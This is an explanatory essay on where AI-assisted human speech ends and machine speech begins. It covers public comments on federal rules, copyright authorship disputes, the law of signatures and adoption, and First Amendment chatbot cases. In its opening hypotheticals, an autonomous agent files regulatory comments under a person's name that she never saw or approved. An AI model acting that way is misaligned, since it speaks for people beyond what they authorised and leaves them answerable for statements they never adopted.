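# Where AI-assisted human speech ends and machine speech begins

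## Which kinds of AI use have to be told apart?

People now commonly use artificial intelligence (AI) programs to write letters to officials, posts on websites and comments on proposed regulations. The same program can correct someone's spelling, write thousands of letters for a lobbying firm, or run unattended and post text that nobody chose. Courts, public agencies, websites and AI companies treat some of these uses as ordinary human speech and others as something else, and they draw the line in different places. Public comments on proposed government rules are useful for comparing these uses, because American law has a settled procedure for receiving comments and agencies dealt with organised letter-writing long before AI.

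Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency proposes tighter limits on smoke from wood stoves, and a woman who heats her house with one wants to object. She writes a page about her winters and her fuel bills, has an AI program fix the grammar, and submits the result through Regulations.gov, the federal government's website for public comments.

In a second case, she types three points instead of writing the page: the stove is her only heat when the power fails, a new one costs more than she has, and two years is too short a deadline. The program turns them into a letter. She reads it, finds that it says what she meant, and sends it. Services of this kind already exist. Federal Regulation Digest's *Comment Helper* offers a drafting tool on each regulation's page, where a visitor describes a concern and the AI drafts a comment. Even a minimal prompt can produce a convincing comment, as Febrizio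 (2023) found in January 2023 when using ChatGPT to comment on a Labor Department rule.

Next, she gives the program the same three points but sends the letter without reading it. The letter may be identical to the one she would have read and approved.

In the fourth version, she no longer initiates the letter. An organiser who opposes the rule has a list of names, including hers, and has the program write a different letter for each. In the last version, she set up an AI agent months earlier with a standing instruction to object to every new environmental proposal. The agent files a comment on wood stoves the morning the proposal appears, before she knows it exists.

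The first three are AI-assisted comments, in which one person decides to comment, has AI help write some or all of the words, and sends the result as her own. The organiser's letters are an AI-produced campaign, in which one organiser generates many comments and sends them under many names. The last comes from an autonomous agent, an AI system that takes actions such as filing or posting without a person approving each one.

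### What the software does

ChatGPT and similar assistants run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces a reply by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. The user's instructions steer the result, and the model fills any gaps they leave with something plausible. When the resident's three points become a full page, the model has supplied the rest, including reasons, tone and sometimes facts that the resident never mentioned.

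An agent adds the means to act. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips the model with tools. It adds that people can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents do. A language model on its own only returns text, which a person must then use, while an agent can fill in a comment form and submit it.

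### Four questions

Four questions separate the resident's cases. Who chose the words? Who read the text and accepted it as their own statement before it was sent? Whose name is on the comment, and what did that person agree to? Who or what sent it, and how many times?

| Case | Who chose the words? | Did the person named adopt them? | Whose name, with what consent? | Who sent it, how many times? |
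|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | The resident, with AI corrections | Yes | Hers, with full consent | She did, once |
| Letter from three points | AI, around her points | Yes | Hers, with full consent | She did, once |
| Unread letter | AI, around her points | No | Hers; she agreed to send it but not to its contents | She did, once |
| Organiser's list | AI, on the organiser's instructions | Only those who saw and accepted their letter | Names on the list; consent may be full, vague or absent | The organiser, thousands of times |
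| Standing instruction | AI, on a general instruction | No | Hers or the agent's; she agreed in advance to comments she had not seen | The agent, on every new proposal |

Every row involves AI, so learning that someone used it rules out none of them. Learning that no one used AI settles just as little, because form letters and falsely attributed comments can both be produced without a language model. An organiser can write a form letter by hand and ask ten thousand supporters to sign it. The supporters didn't choose the words, but each may have read and adopted them. A falsely attributed comment is one filed under the name of a person who did not agree to it or does not exist, and someone can produce many of these by pasting a human-written paragraph into the comment form under strangers' names.

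Politicians also routinely adopt words someone else chose when they deliver speeches drafted by speechwriters. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) compares AI use to this practice. It suggests that help with spelling and grammar may be uncontroversial, especially for members who are not native speakers of their parliament's language, and identifies the problem as undisclosed text that may not reflect its supposed author's intentions. A politician who reads the speech before delivering it can catch such a mismatch. The resident can do the same with her letter, so the letter she read and the one she didn't belong in different rows, even if the agency receives the same text both times.

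Official vocabulary has been less precise than this. Richard Revesz, then head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, set out the government's approach in *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024). He defined computer-generated comments as those a computer tool generates "in part or in full", which covers both the resident's three-point letter and the organiser's thousands. Revesz treated mass comments and falsely attributed comments as separate problems, and he acknowledged that AI might help someone new to the process. In Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023), the regulatory scholar Steve Balla said the real worry was the combination of all three: a massive amount of computer-generated text under false names. Of the four questions, this worry concerns consent and number at least as much as wording.

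Technical checks can be just as incomplete. Revesz wrote that Regulations.gov used a reCAPTCHA test to help ensure that submitters were human. Such a test helps show whether a person is submitting the form, but not who composed the comment or whether the person named on it has ever seen it. An organiser can also have an employee pass the test repeatedly, for one comment after another.

Actual filings often mix human and AI writing. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a test of 144 comments to the Federal Communications Commission, using software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The software flagged some AI in 13 of them and judged only two to be AI throughout. In a mixed filing from the satellite company Embratel TVSAT, the opening sections, on foreign ownership and licensing milestones, scored as human, while most of the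 later sections, on more routine rules, scored above 50 percent. The scores are estimates, but one would expect this pattern if lawyers wrote the parts that mattered most to their client and let a program draft the rest. The institute's post is itself an example of adopting words written by AI. A note at the top discloses that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote all of it from prompts by the institute's president, Scott Wallsten.

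Extra Small's *DRAFT* (2026), a comment responding to NIST's request about agent security, is at the far end of the range. It carries the signature of an "autonomous AI agent" and argues from the agent's own operating experience. It also includes a line in Chinese requiring "D", the agent's creator, to approve it before submission. If D reads the draft and agrees to send it as D's own statement, a person has adopted it, whatever the signature. If D merely lets it through as the agent's view, a person has approved sending it, but nobody has adopted the words. If D had instead told the agent to answer every such request, D would have neither approved nor adopted the comment, though the text could be the same in all three cases.

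### Notice and comment

Most federal regulations in the United States go through a procedure called notice and comment. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text) requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule and give "interested persons" a chance to submit "written data, views, or arguments". The agency must then consider the relevant material they submit and issue, with the final rule, a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and the agency responds to the major criticisms in the statement accompanying the final rule.

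Agencies must consider comments and address the significant ones, so a single comment with a new fact can oblige an agency to answer. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has warned that an agency may breach the duty to consider comments if it relies on severely skewed staff summaries, according to a contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

A comment can also change the rule. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match them with the rules that followed. Among comments matched to provisions that an agency then modified, about 11 percent had their wording taken directly into the final text. For provisions that the agency added, the figure was 26 percent. Models did most of the matching and labelling, so the percentages are approximate, though human checks on samples mostly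 agreed. If agencies take wording from comments at anything like these rates, who chose the words matters for the content of regulations as well as for etiquette.

The Office of the Federal Register says the public comment process is "not like a ballot initiative", and an agency may not decide by counting supporters against opponents, but people still count. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, proposed changing federal grantmaking, and in July 2026 McKenzie (2026), a science policy reporter, reported 496,769 comments on the proposal. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* cited an analysis in which about 94 percent of the roughly 51,000 comments posted by then were opposed, and treated this as a clear verdict on public sentiment. Commenters select themselves, so the percentage describes the people who wrote in and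 can't be used as a poll.

The larger number was wrong because Regulations.gov asked anyone attaching a file how many people it represented and added the answer to the public count, as *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (Haddad and Marcum, 2026) showed. Haddad and Marcum entered 999,999 on one comment about federal land, and by the next day a count of 310 had passed a million. One person could inflate the count this way without AI. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026), by the same two analysts, later established that the government removed the question on September 4, 2026. By October, the grants proposal still showed 496,606 comments received and 164,654 posted.

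Large counts draw attention partly because they are rare. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) found that published comments on Regulations.gov rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, and that a few proposals drew very large, organised responses. There is some evidence that numbers also influence officials. *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from Judge-Lord's study of mass comment campaigns, reports that agencies are more likely to address concerns about distributive justice (who gains from a rule and who loses) when more people raise them, and that pressure campaigns likely affect members of Congress. Large numbers of comments affect local boards too. In Southern California, more than 20,000 comments against a gas-appliance proposal came from one company's AI tools, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California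 Air Decision*.

### Access and authenticity

Help with writing matters here because the procedure favours people who already know how to use it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes notice and comment as dominated by repeat players who can pay for technical work, and contrasts a layperson's heartfelt but naïve letter with a critique by sophisticated counsel. AI could explain what a proposal changes, find the parts of the record that bear on a person's worry, and help her put it in terms the agency must address. The resident with the wood stove might learn that her remark about power cuts is evidence on whether the rule's deadline is workable. A rule against AI text would inconvenience a law firm, but it would be a greater burden on someone who writes English with difficulty and might keep her out altogether.

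The help becomes a problem if the model's concerns displace the resident's. Spangher and colleagues also asked language models how proposed rules should change, and only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched comments people had written. The models' feedback was general and lacked much of the citations and lived experience that people supplied. Most of the models also sided more with government commenters than with labor unions, and telling them to answer as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew. The models had to find their own objections in this test, so it is closer to the case of the agent with a standing instruction than to that of the resident with three points of her own. Still, the model will tend to fill any gaps in her prompt with the same kind of feedback.

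Officials can also learn from letters and comments. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that governments still need them because opinion polls, though better protected from AI distortion for now, capture detailed or nuanced views poorly. The people who read comments also experience them as more than data. In *AI and Public Comment* (Erickson, 2026), which drew on 26 interviews about handling comments, one interviewee likened getting the first comment to "Christmas day" and the longer run of them to a big family gathering with a weird uncle. Both comparisons make sense only if the comments come from people.

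For much of the range the two interests are compatible. The case for access is mostly about who chooses the words, and an agency could accept any amount of help with wording while still requiring that the person named has read the comment and agreed to send it. The two interests still conflict over effort. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan collects evidence on institutions that used the labour of writing as a filter, and ranks highest a Yale study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on a freelancing site. AI use raised applicants' callback rate by 51 percent, while the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 51 percent and employers turned to work history instead. The figures will not carry over to agency comments, because commenters do not compete for room in the record the way applicants compete for a job, but the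 mechanism probably will. An agency now has less reason to take a careful, personal page as a sign that somebody cared enough to spend an evening on it, even when the sender has read and meant every word.

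## Who is the author when a person prompts and a machine writes?

American law has two answers to this question. In copyright, the author is the person who controlled the work's expression, meaning its particular words, lines or sounds. In the law on false statements and court filings, the author is the person who had authority over the text and sent it out, because that person has to answer for it. The woman with the wood stove, who typed three points and approved the letter a program made from them, probably has no copyright in most of its wording, but the letter is still her statement.

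### Control over the wording

Courts faced an early version of this question with photography. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, the company argued that photographs lacked human authorship because a machine produced them. The Supreme Court disagreed. It defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and listed Sarony's contributions, which included posing Wilde, choosing and arranging the costume and draperies, arranging the light and shade, and drawing out the expression he wanted. The government relies on this list in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a current case about AI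 art.

By contrast, nobody claimed to have made any such choices in the case brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist. He applied to register the image *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as the owner, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, refused. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, mainly because so much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children.

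Thaler's side, the Artificial Inventor Project, argues that nothing in the Act prohibits copyright in AI-generated works and that corporations have counted as authors for more than a century. It also cites Britain's 1988 amendment, which made the author of a computer-generated work the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Under a rule like that, the resident might be the author of her letter. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), Thaler asked the US Supreme Court whether a work can have copyright without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a person. The Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026.

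That left the D.C. Circuit's decision in place, but the decision covers very little of what people do with AI. The judges expressly did not decide how much human direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool, as IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) points out.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the output. Copyright has never covered ideas, only their expression, and the Office regards most prompts as ideas that the system expresses in its own way.

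The Copyright Office illustrated this by asking Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in foggy weather, with a long string of photographic specifications. The image included the glasses and pipe but not the highly detailed wood that the prompt called for. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, coloring or pose, so Gemini supplied them, and it also added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

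Its example for text is closer to the resident's letter. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the program chooses the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. The resident supplied more than a topic and a style, since the power cuts, the price of a new stove and the short deadline all came from her. But copyright doesn't protect these facts and arguments, and the program wrote the sentences that express them.

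Older cases about hired help give a rough scale for such contributions. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data, and the Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author of the program. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled maps and directed a printing firm in detail as it combined them, and the Third Circuit held that he could be the author of the result. The printer's work needed only "simple transcription". An AI program that corrects the resident's spelling does something like the printer's job, while one that turns three points into a page is much closer to the programmers.

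People can still own a good deal of what they make with AI. The U.S. Copyright Office protects text a person wrote, even in a work that also contains AI material, and it protects creative ways of selecting, arranging or changing AI material. The artist Kris Kashtanova holds copyright in the words and layout of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not in the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney produced. Kashtanova later drew a face with roses by hand and had an AI system render it realistically. The Office registered that work too, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in the result. By the same reasoning, a resident who wrote a full page and had AI polish it would keep her rights in the sentences that remained.

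Some cases are hard to classify as either prompting or editing. *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, welcomes the Office's position on editing but doubts that anyone can separate it from repeated prompting. That doubt is reasonable for text. Suppose the resident tells the program to open with the power cuts, drop the paragraph about air quality and replace "financial hardship" with "I can't pay for it". These are three more prompts, and each determines something specific in the letter. The Office accepts that tools can let a user control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements", and it gives ChatGPT's editing features as an example. So typing an instruction into a prompt box shouldn't count against her if the instruction determines the wording. Whether a handful of such changes meets copyright's minimum requirement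 for creativity depends on the case.

Japan's guidelines, as the US Copyright Office summarises them, include the number of generation attempts and the user's selection from several outputs among the factors to weigh. Under the American approach, these factors count for almost nothing on their own. Jason Allen is challenging that position.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney in 2022, and it won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition. By his account, he entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four images, and he could pick one and ask for four variations on it. Once he accepted an image, he retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He then applied to register the whole picture without mentioning AI, and the Office learned that he had used Midjourney from press coverage of his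 win.

The Office offered to register Allen's own contributions if he included a brief disclaimer of the part Midjourney had generated. He refused. He sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024 and asked the judge in August 2025 to decide the case in his favour without a trial. In his motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he stressed that the work "literally won a state art competition". The Office replied in its brief of January 2026 that it does not judge artistic merit. It had denied that all of the picture's originality was Allen's, but had never called the picture unoriginal.

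Allen's main argument is that photographers get copyright even when they get the picture by luck, so the Copyright Office cannot hold AI users to a standard of precise control that it applies to nobody else. The Office answered that randomness does not by itself rule out copyright, but that the amount of randomness shows where the expression came from. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" had produced twelve green owl pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eyes. Midjourney warned users in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. In the Office's view, nothing Allen described compared with Sarony posing Wilde and arranging the drapery.

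Allen's refusal to disclose his prompts helps the Office, because without them nobody can tell how much of the image he specified. He compared them to a magician's trick that seems less impressive once people know how it works. His comparison with photography still has some force. When a stationary camera photographs a wild animal, the animal decides when to appear and how to stand, yet the Office accepts that the photographer may own the picture because of the angle, location, speed and exposure. Those choices give the photographer fairly little control, so the Office can defend treating 624 prompts differently only as a matter of degree. It has said that what matters is how much control the person had, whether or not they could foresee the result.

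Allen also argues that an artist can adopt an accident. He relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings made from old paintings. The Second Circuit remarked there that if a clap of thunder jolted an engraver's hand, the engraver could adopt the resulting variation and copyright it. The Office reads the remark narrowly, because the engraver's slip was still the engraver's own work and Allen wants to adopt work that something else did. The law professor Daniel Gervais made the same point in a comment that the Office quotes, saying that a person who walks into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, has not become a painter. Communications of the ACM's *AI Authorship Revisited* adds that finding a beautiful rock doesn't give anyone a copyright in it, and that the remark conflicts with *Feist*, a later Supreme Court decision that requires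 human creativity.

The hours Allen spent do not help him either, since copyright does not reward effort. The Office compares each new prompt to another roll of the dice, after which the user can take the result or try again. This describes the Midjourney of 2022 fairly well. The Office noted that nothing in the record showed Allen's first 623 prompts influencing the 624th. It also noted that the case does not concern image models released from early 2025, which let users edit a picture by describing changes in plain English. A chat assistant revising a letter normally works from the previous draft and the instructions given so far. A ruling for the Office would therefore not rule out authorship for someone who has directed a text line by line.

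As of July 7, 2026, Allen's request was still before the court, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Both sides had finished their written arguments in February. If Allen wins, the court will probably order the Office to reconsider his application rather than to register the work. A second suit, filed in California in May 2026, may be harder for the Office to defend because Ankit Sahni started from something he undoubtedly authored. He took a photograph of a sunset and had software repaint it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

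Whatever the courts decide, the control test is hard to enforce. *AI Authorship Revisited* observes that registration officials usually can't tell from a work whether a person or an AI system made it. Thaler could easily have obtained his certificate by not mentioning the machine. The Office depends on applicants to describe their process honestly. It says it has granted thousands of registrations for works made with AI, so applicants often have little to lose by disclosing that they used it.

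### Authority over the statement

Ownership of the wording hardly matters for a comment to an agency, because nobody needs a copyright to object to a rule. If the resident has no copyright in her letter, a neighbour may copy it freely, but the agency still has to consider the facts in it. Whether the Constitution protects the program's wording is a separate question. The agency needs to know whether the letter is her statement, and the law of fraud has a better-developed test for that.

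The leading case is *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). An investment adviser had helped prepare prospectuses for a group of mutual funds. Investors alleged that the prospectuses misled readers about the adviser's tolerance of a harmful kind of rapid trading. They sued the adviser under Rule 10b-5, a securities regulation that forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement of material fact. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the adviser had not made the statements. The maker is the person or body with "ultimate authority over the statement", including its content and whether and how to communicate it. The funds were legally separate from the adviser and had that authority, even if the adviser drafted every line.

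Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, compared this to a speech. Even if a speechwriter drafts all of it, the person who delivers it controls the content and takes the credit or the blame. The comparison fits the resident almost exactly if an AI program takes the speechwriter's place, because the program could only suggest what to say, while she could have changed the letter, thrown it away or sent it somewhere else.

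"Control" therefore means something different under *Janus* than it does in copyright. Allen could reject any image Midjourney gave him, but the Copyright Office does not treat that power as a sign of authorship. Under *Janus*, a person who can veto the whole text needs little else to count as its maker.

The dissenters in *Janus* objected that several people can make a statement together, and that the majority's test could let the people behind a falsehood escape liability. The Court partly addressed this problem in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors that a client company had $10 million in confirmed assets, although he knew it had recently reported less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the content. An appeals court found that the boss, not Lorenzo, was the maker of the statements, even though Lorenzo had signed the emails. The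 Supreme Court still held Lorenzo liable, because someone who knowingly passes on false statements to defraud can violate other parts of the same SEC rule.

Both decisions interpret a securities regulation, and neither governs public comments, but they help in thinking about the organiser with the list of names. A name at the bottom of a letter is strong evidence of who made the statement, but Lorenzo's emails show that it isn't conclusive. If the organiser decides what the letters contain and whether they go out, the organiser has the authority over them. An organiser who knows that the letters contain falsehoods could not fairly escape blame by pointing to the people whose names are on them or to the program that wrote them.

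The table sets the two tests side by side, with an ordinary form letter for comparison.

| How the letter came about | Copyright in the wording | Whose statement is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The resident wrote it and AI corrected the grammar | Hers | Hers |
| AI wrote it from her three points, and she read and sent it | Probably none, apart from any phrases of her own that survive | Hers |
| AI drafted it, and she rewrote or rearranged much of it | Hers in the changes and arrangement, if creative enough | Hers |
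| AI wrote it from her three points, and she sent it unread | Probably none, apart from any phrases of her own that survive | Hers to answer for, though she never adopted its contents |
| An organiser wrote it by hand, and she read and signed it | The organiser's | Hers |

In the last row, none of the letter's wording is hers and no machine was involved, but few people would deny that she made a statement by signing it. A rule that disqualified AI-drafted comments because the sender did not write them would also disqualify this letter.

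### What a signature certifies

Courts routinely make people responsible for words that others wrote. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every filing. Whoever presents the paper to the court certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. The rule does not require the signer to have written any of it, and junior lawyers and paralegals have long drafted papers for others to sign.

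*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) showed how this applies to AI. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing an airline over an injury, used ChatGPT for legal research and put the cases it gave him into a brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking them. Several of the cases did not exist, and when the court asked for copies, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. He found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but he faulted the lawyers for failing to check the filing and for standing by it after others had questioned it. Courts have since penalised many other lawyers, and people representing themselves, for the same kind of mistake.

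LoDuca is the closest legal counterpart to the resident who sends her letter unread. He did not write the brief or know what was wrong with it, but the court held him responsible because he had signed it. Until 1993, the text of Rule 11 treated a signature as certifying that the signer had read the paper. The current version drops those words and relies on the duty of reasonable inquiry, which is hard to meet without reading the paper.

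Lawyers also write for people who then appear in court alone, and the profession has disagreed for decades about whether they may do so in secret. In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), the Tenth Circuit held that a lawyer who ghostwrites an appeal brief must sign it. Judges read filings by unrepresented people generously, so a hidden lawyer could give them an unfair advantage, and a lawyer who never signs avoids the duties that come with a signature. But in a 2007 formal opinion, the American Bar Association's ethics committee saw no need for disclosure, since a judge can usually tell from the quality of a filing that a lawyer has helped, and a litigant who files it isn't claiming to have written it alone.

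The committee's second reason carries over well to AI-assisted comments. People who send an agency a letter are telling it what they think and know, and they make no promise about who found the words. The Tenth Circuit's concern about accountability carries over less well. A court can discipline a ghostwriting lawyer, so requiring the lawyer's signature adds someone who can answer for the brief. Naming a language model in a comment adds no one, and all of the responsibility stays with the person who sent it. (An agent that posts without being asked makes even that person harder to identify.)

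### Does adoption mean anything if nobody reads closely?

A sceptic can reply that this makes adoption a formality. People click past terms of service, and fluent prose that seems to agree with you is easy to skim. If the resident glances at the first paragraph and presses the button, her letter differs from the unread one only by a few seconds of reading.

Legal rules do not really settle who the author is. Contract law generally binds people who sign without reading, and courts can punish them under Rule 11. These rules determine who bears the consequences, but they don't show that the signer agreed with every sentence. The threat of a penalty at least gives lawyers a reason to read what they file. Knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime, but a merely careless commenter faces no comparable penalty, so the agency cannot rely on her signature as much as a judge can rely on a lawyer's.

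Even a quick reading can catch some kinds of mistakes. The resident knows her own house best, so if the program has wrongly given her two asthmatic children or a stove from 1974, she is likely to notice. If it has invented a study of particulate emissions, she has no reason to doubt it, and a second reading would hardly help. Mata's lawyers had legal training and still let false cases through. The resident's approval is therefore a good reason to trust what the letter says about her circumstances and her position on the rule, but little reason to trust its technical claims, which the agency would have to check anyway.

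Experiments suggest that people separate the two ideas of authorship in much the same way. In the first study in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), participants felt less ownership of AI-generated text than of text they had written themselves, even when the system had personalised it for them. Yet in most cases they did not name the AI as an author when publishing the text online. They felt the least ownership, and mentioned the AI most often, when they were handed a finished text. In a larger second study, participants were more likely to credit a fictional human ghostwriter than an AI.

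Some participants may have considered the text and accepted it as theirs, but others may have seen no need to credit software or not thought about it, so the missing credits don't prove adoption. The studies also used short personal texts, and people might pay more attention to a comment that could affect the cost of heating their homes. The more useful finding is that giving participants more control over the text increased their sense of ownership, while personalising the output did not. The resident would therefore probably feel more strongly that the letter was hers if a drafting tool asked her to choose between versions or rewrite a paragraph than if it imitated her style and gave her a finished page. Having to choose or rewrite would also give her a reason to read the letter.

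## Does free speech law protect words a machine wrote?

The letter about the wood stove is the resident's statement, but whether the government may restrict it because a program wrote the sentences is a separate question. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It limits legislatures, agencies and courts, including courts that order people to pay damages for what they said. It does not bind private companies, so a website is free to ban AI text.

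A free speech right needs a holder, though lawyers usually ask whether a machine's output "is speech". There are three candidates. The user may be speaking through the program. The company may be speaking through the choices it made when it built the model. The audience may have a listener's right, which is a right to receive the words whatever the rights of their source. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, points out in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that nobody in these disputes claims a right for the program itself.

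The company is in the background every time, because it shaped the model. The other two vary.

| Situation | Who speaks through the tool? | Who is the audience? |
|---|---|---|
| The resident reads her AI-drafted letter and sends it | The resident | Anyone who reads the published comment |
| A chatbot talks to its user | The user, but only in what they type | The user |
| A chatbot tells its user something about another person | The user, but only in what they type | The user |
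| An organiser sends AI letters under a list of names | The organiser, and any named person who adopted their letter | Anyone who reads the published comments |
| An agent files on a standing instruction | Doubtful | Anyone who reads the published comment |

Agency staff read comments too, but they do so for the government, which the First Amendment restrains rather than protects.

### *Garcia*: a chatbot talking to its user

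The ruling lawyers discuss most is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. He became attached to one based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide shortly after a last exchange with it. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, claiming among other things that the app was a defective product. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before hearing evidence, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech.

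People normally cannot rely on someone else's constitutional rights in court, but judges make exceptions for sellers, whose customers lose out when the law stops a sale. The Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer. On May 21, 2025, Conway held that Character Technologies was in a similar position and could assert its users' rights. The company also had to show that the output was speech, but "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that it was.

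Conway objected partly to the quality of the company's argument. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games and to people talking on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. She wanted to know how they were alike, and found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) "are speech". Her demand is a little hard to understand, because the Supreme Court's reason for protecting video games, which she went on to quote, suggests an answer. Video games communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot, and a chatbot playing a fantasy queen has at least the character and the dialogue.

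Most of the claims went ahead. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in it. The words "at this stage" left her room to change her mind, and Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, imagined the company's lawyers reading them as an invitation to try again later. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, but Conway declined to send the question to a higher court, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had supported the request. The case settled in January 2026 (Dobson Santiago, *The Listener's First Amendment*, 2026), so no higher court has reviewed her order.

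Character Technologies had also relied only on its users' rights as readers, so Conway did not need to decide whether the company itself was speaking through the way it had trained its model.

### *Walters*: a chatbot talking about someone else

Two days before Conway's order, a state judge in Georgia decided a case about ChatGPT without considering whether its output was speech. In 2023, a journalist had used the program to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money, according to the ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*. The journalist found the error and never published the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

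Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports her holding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". He had received warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. She also found no negligence, reasoning in a passage quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters' theory would make a developer liable for any mistaken output, however careful the developer had been. Finally, she held that Walters could not recover damages.

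Because Walters is a public figure, he also had to prove what lawyers call actual malice. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), this meant he needed clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they probably were. The Supreme Court derived this standard from the First Amendment in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Dobson Santiago concludes that a court applying it to ChatGPT has in effect treated the output as capable of defaming someone, and FIRE argues that words which are not speech cannot defame. Together, these claims suggest that the court treated ChatGPT's output as speech. That inference is sensible, but the case is a weak precedent for it, because a judge can apply a familiar rule without deciding whether she had to, and Cason could have ruled for OpenAI on any one of her three grounds.

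Companies may also describe their output differently depending on what they need. In this case, Character Technologies wanted the Constitution to protect its chatbots' words. OpenAI, in its terms of use, told ChatGPT's users that they were getting "draft language" and had to take "ultimate responsibility for the content being published". The two positions are compatible if the output is a draft that becomes somebody's statement only when a person adopts it, but then the company has less to claim as its own speech.

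In a newer case, by contrast, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements by its AI tools. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes his theory of actual malice as one where a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". If a court accepted that theory, a chatbot's output could become evidence of what the company knew. But a chatbot can produce a false admission about its maker as easily as the kind of false accusation Walters complained about.

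### Justice Barrett's question

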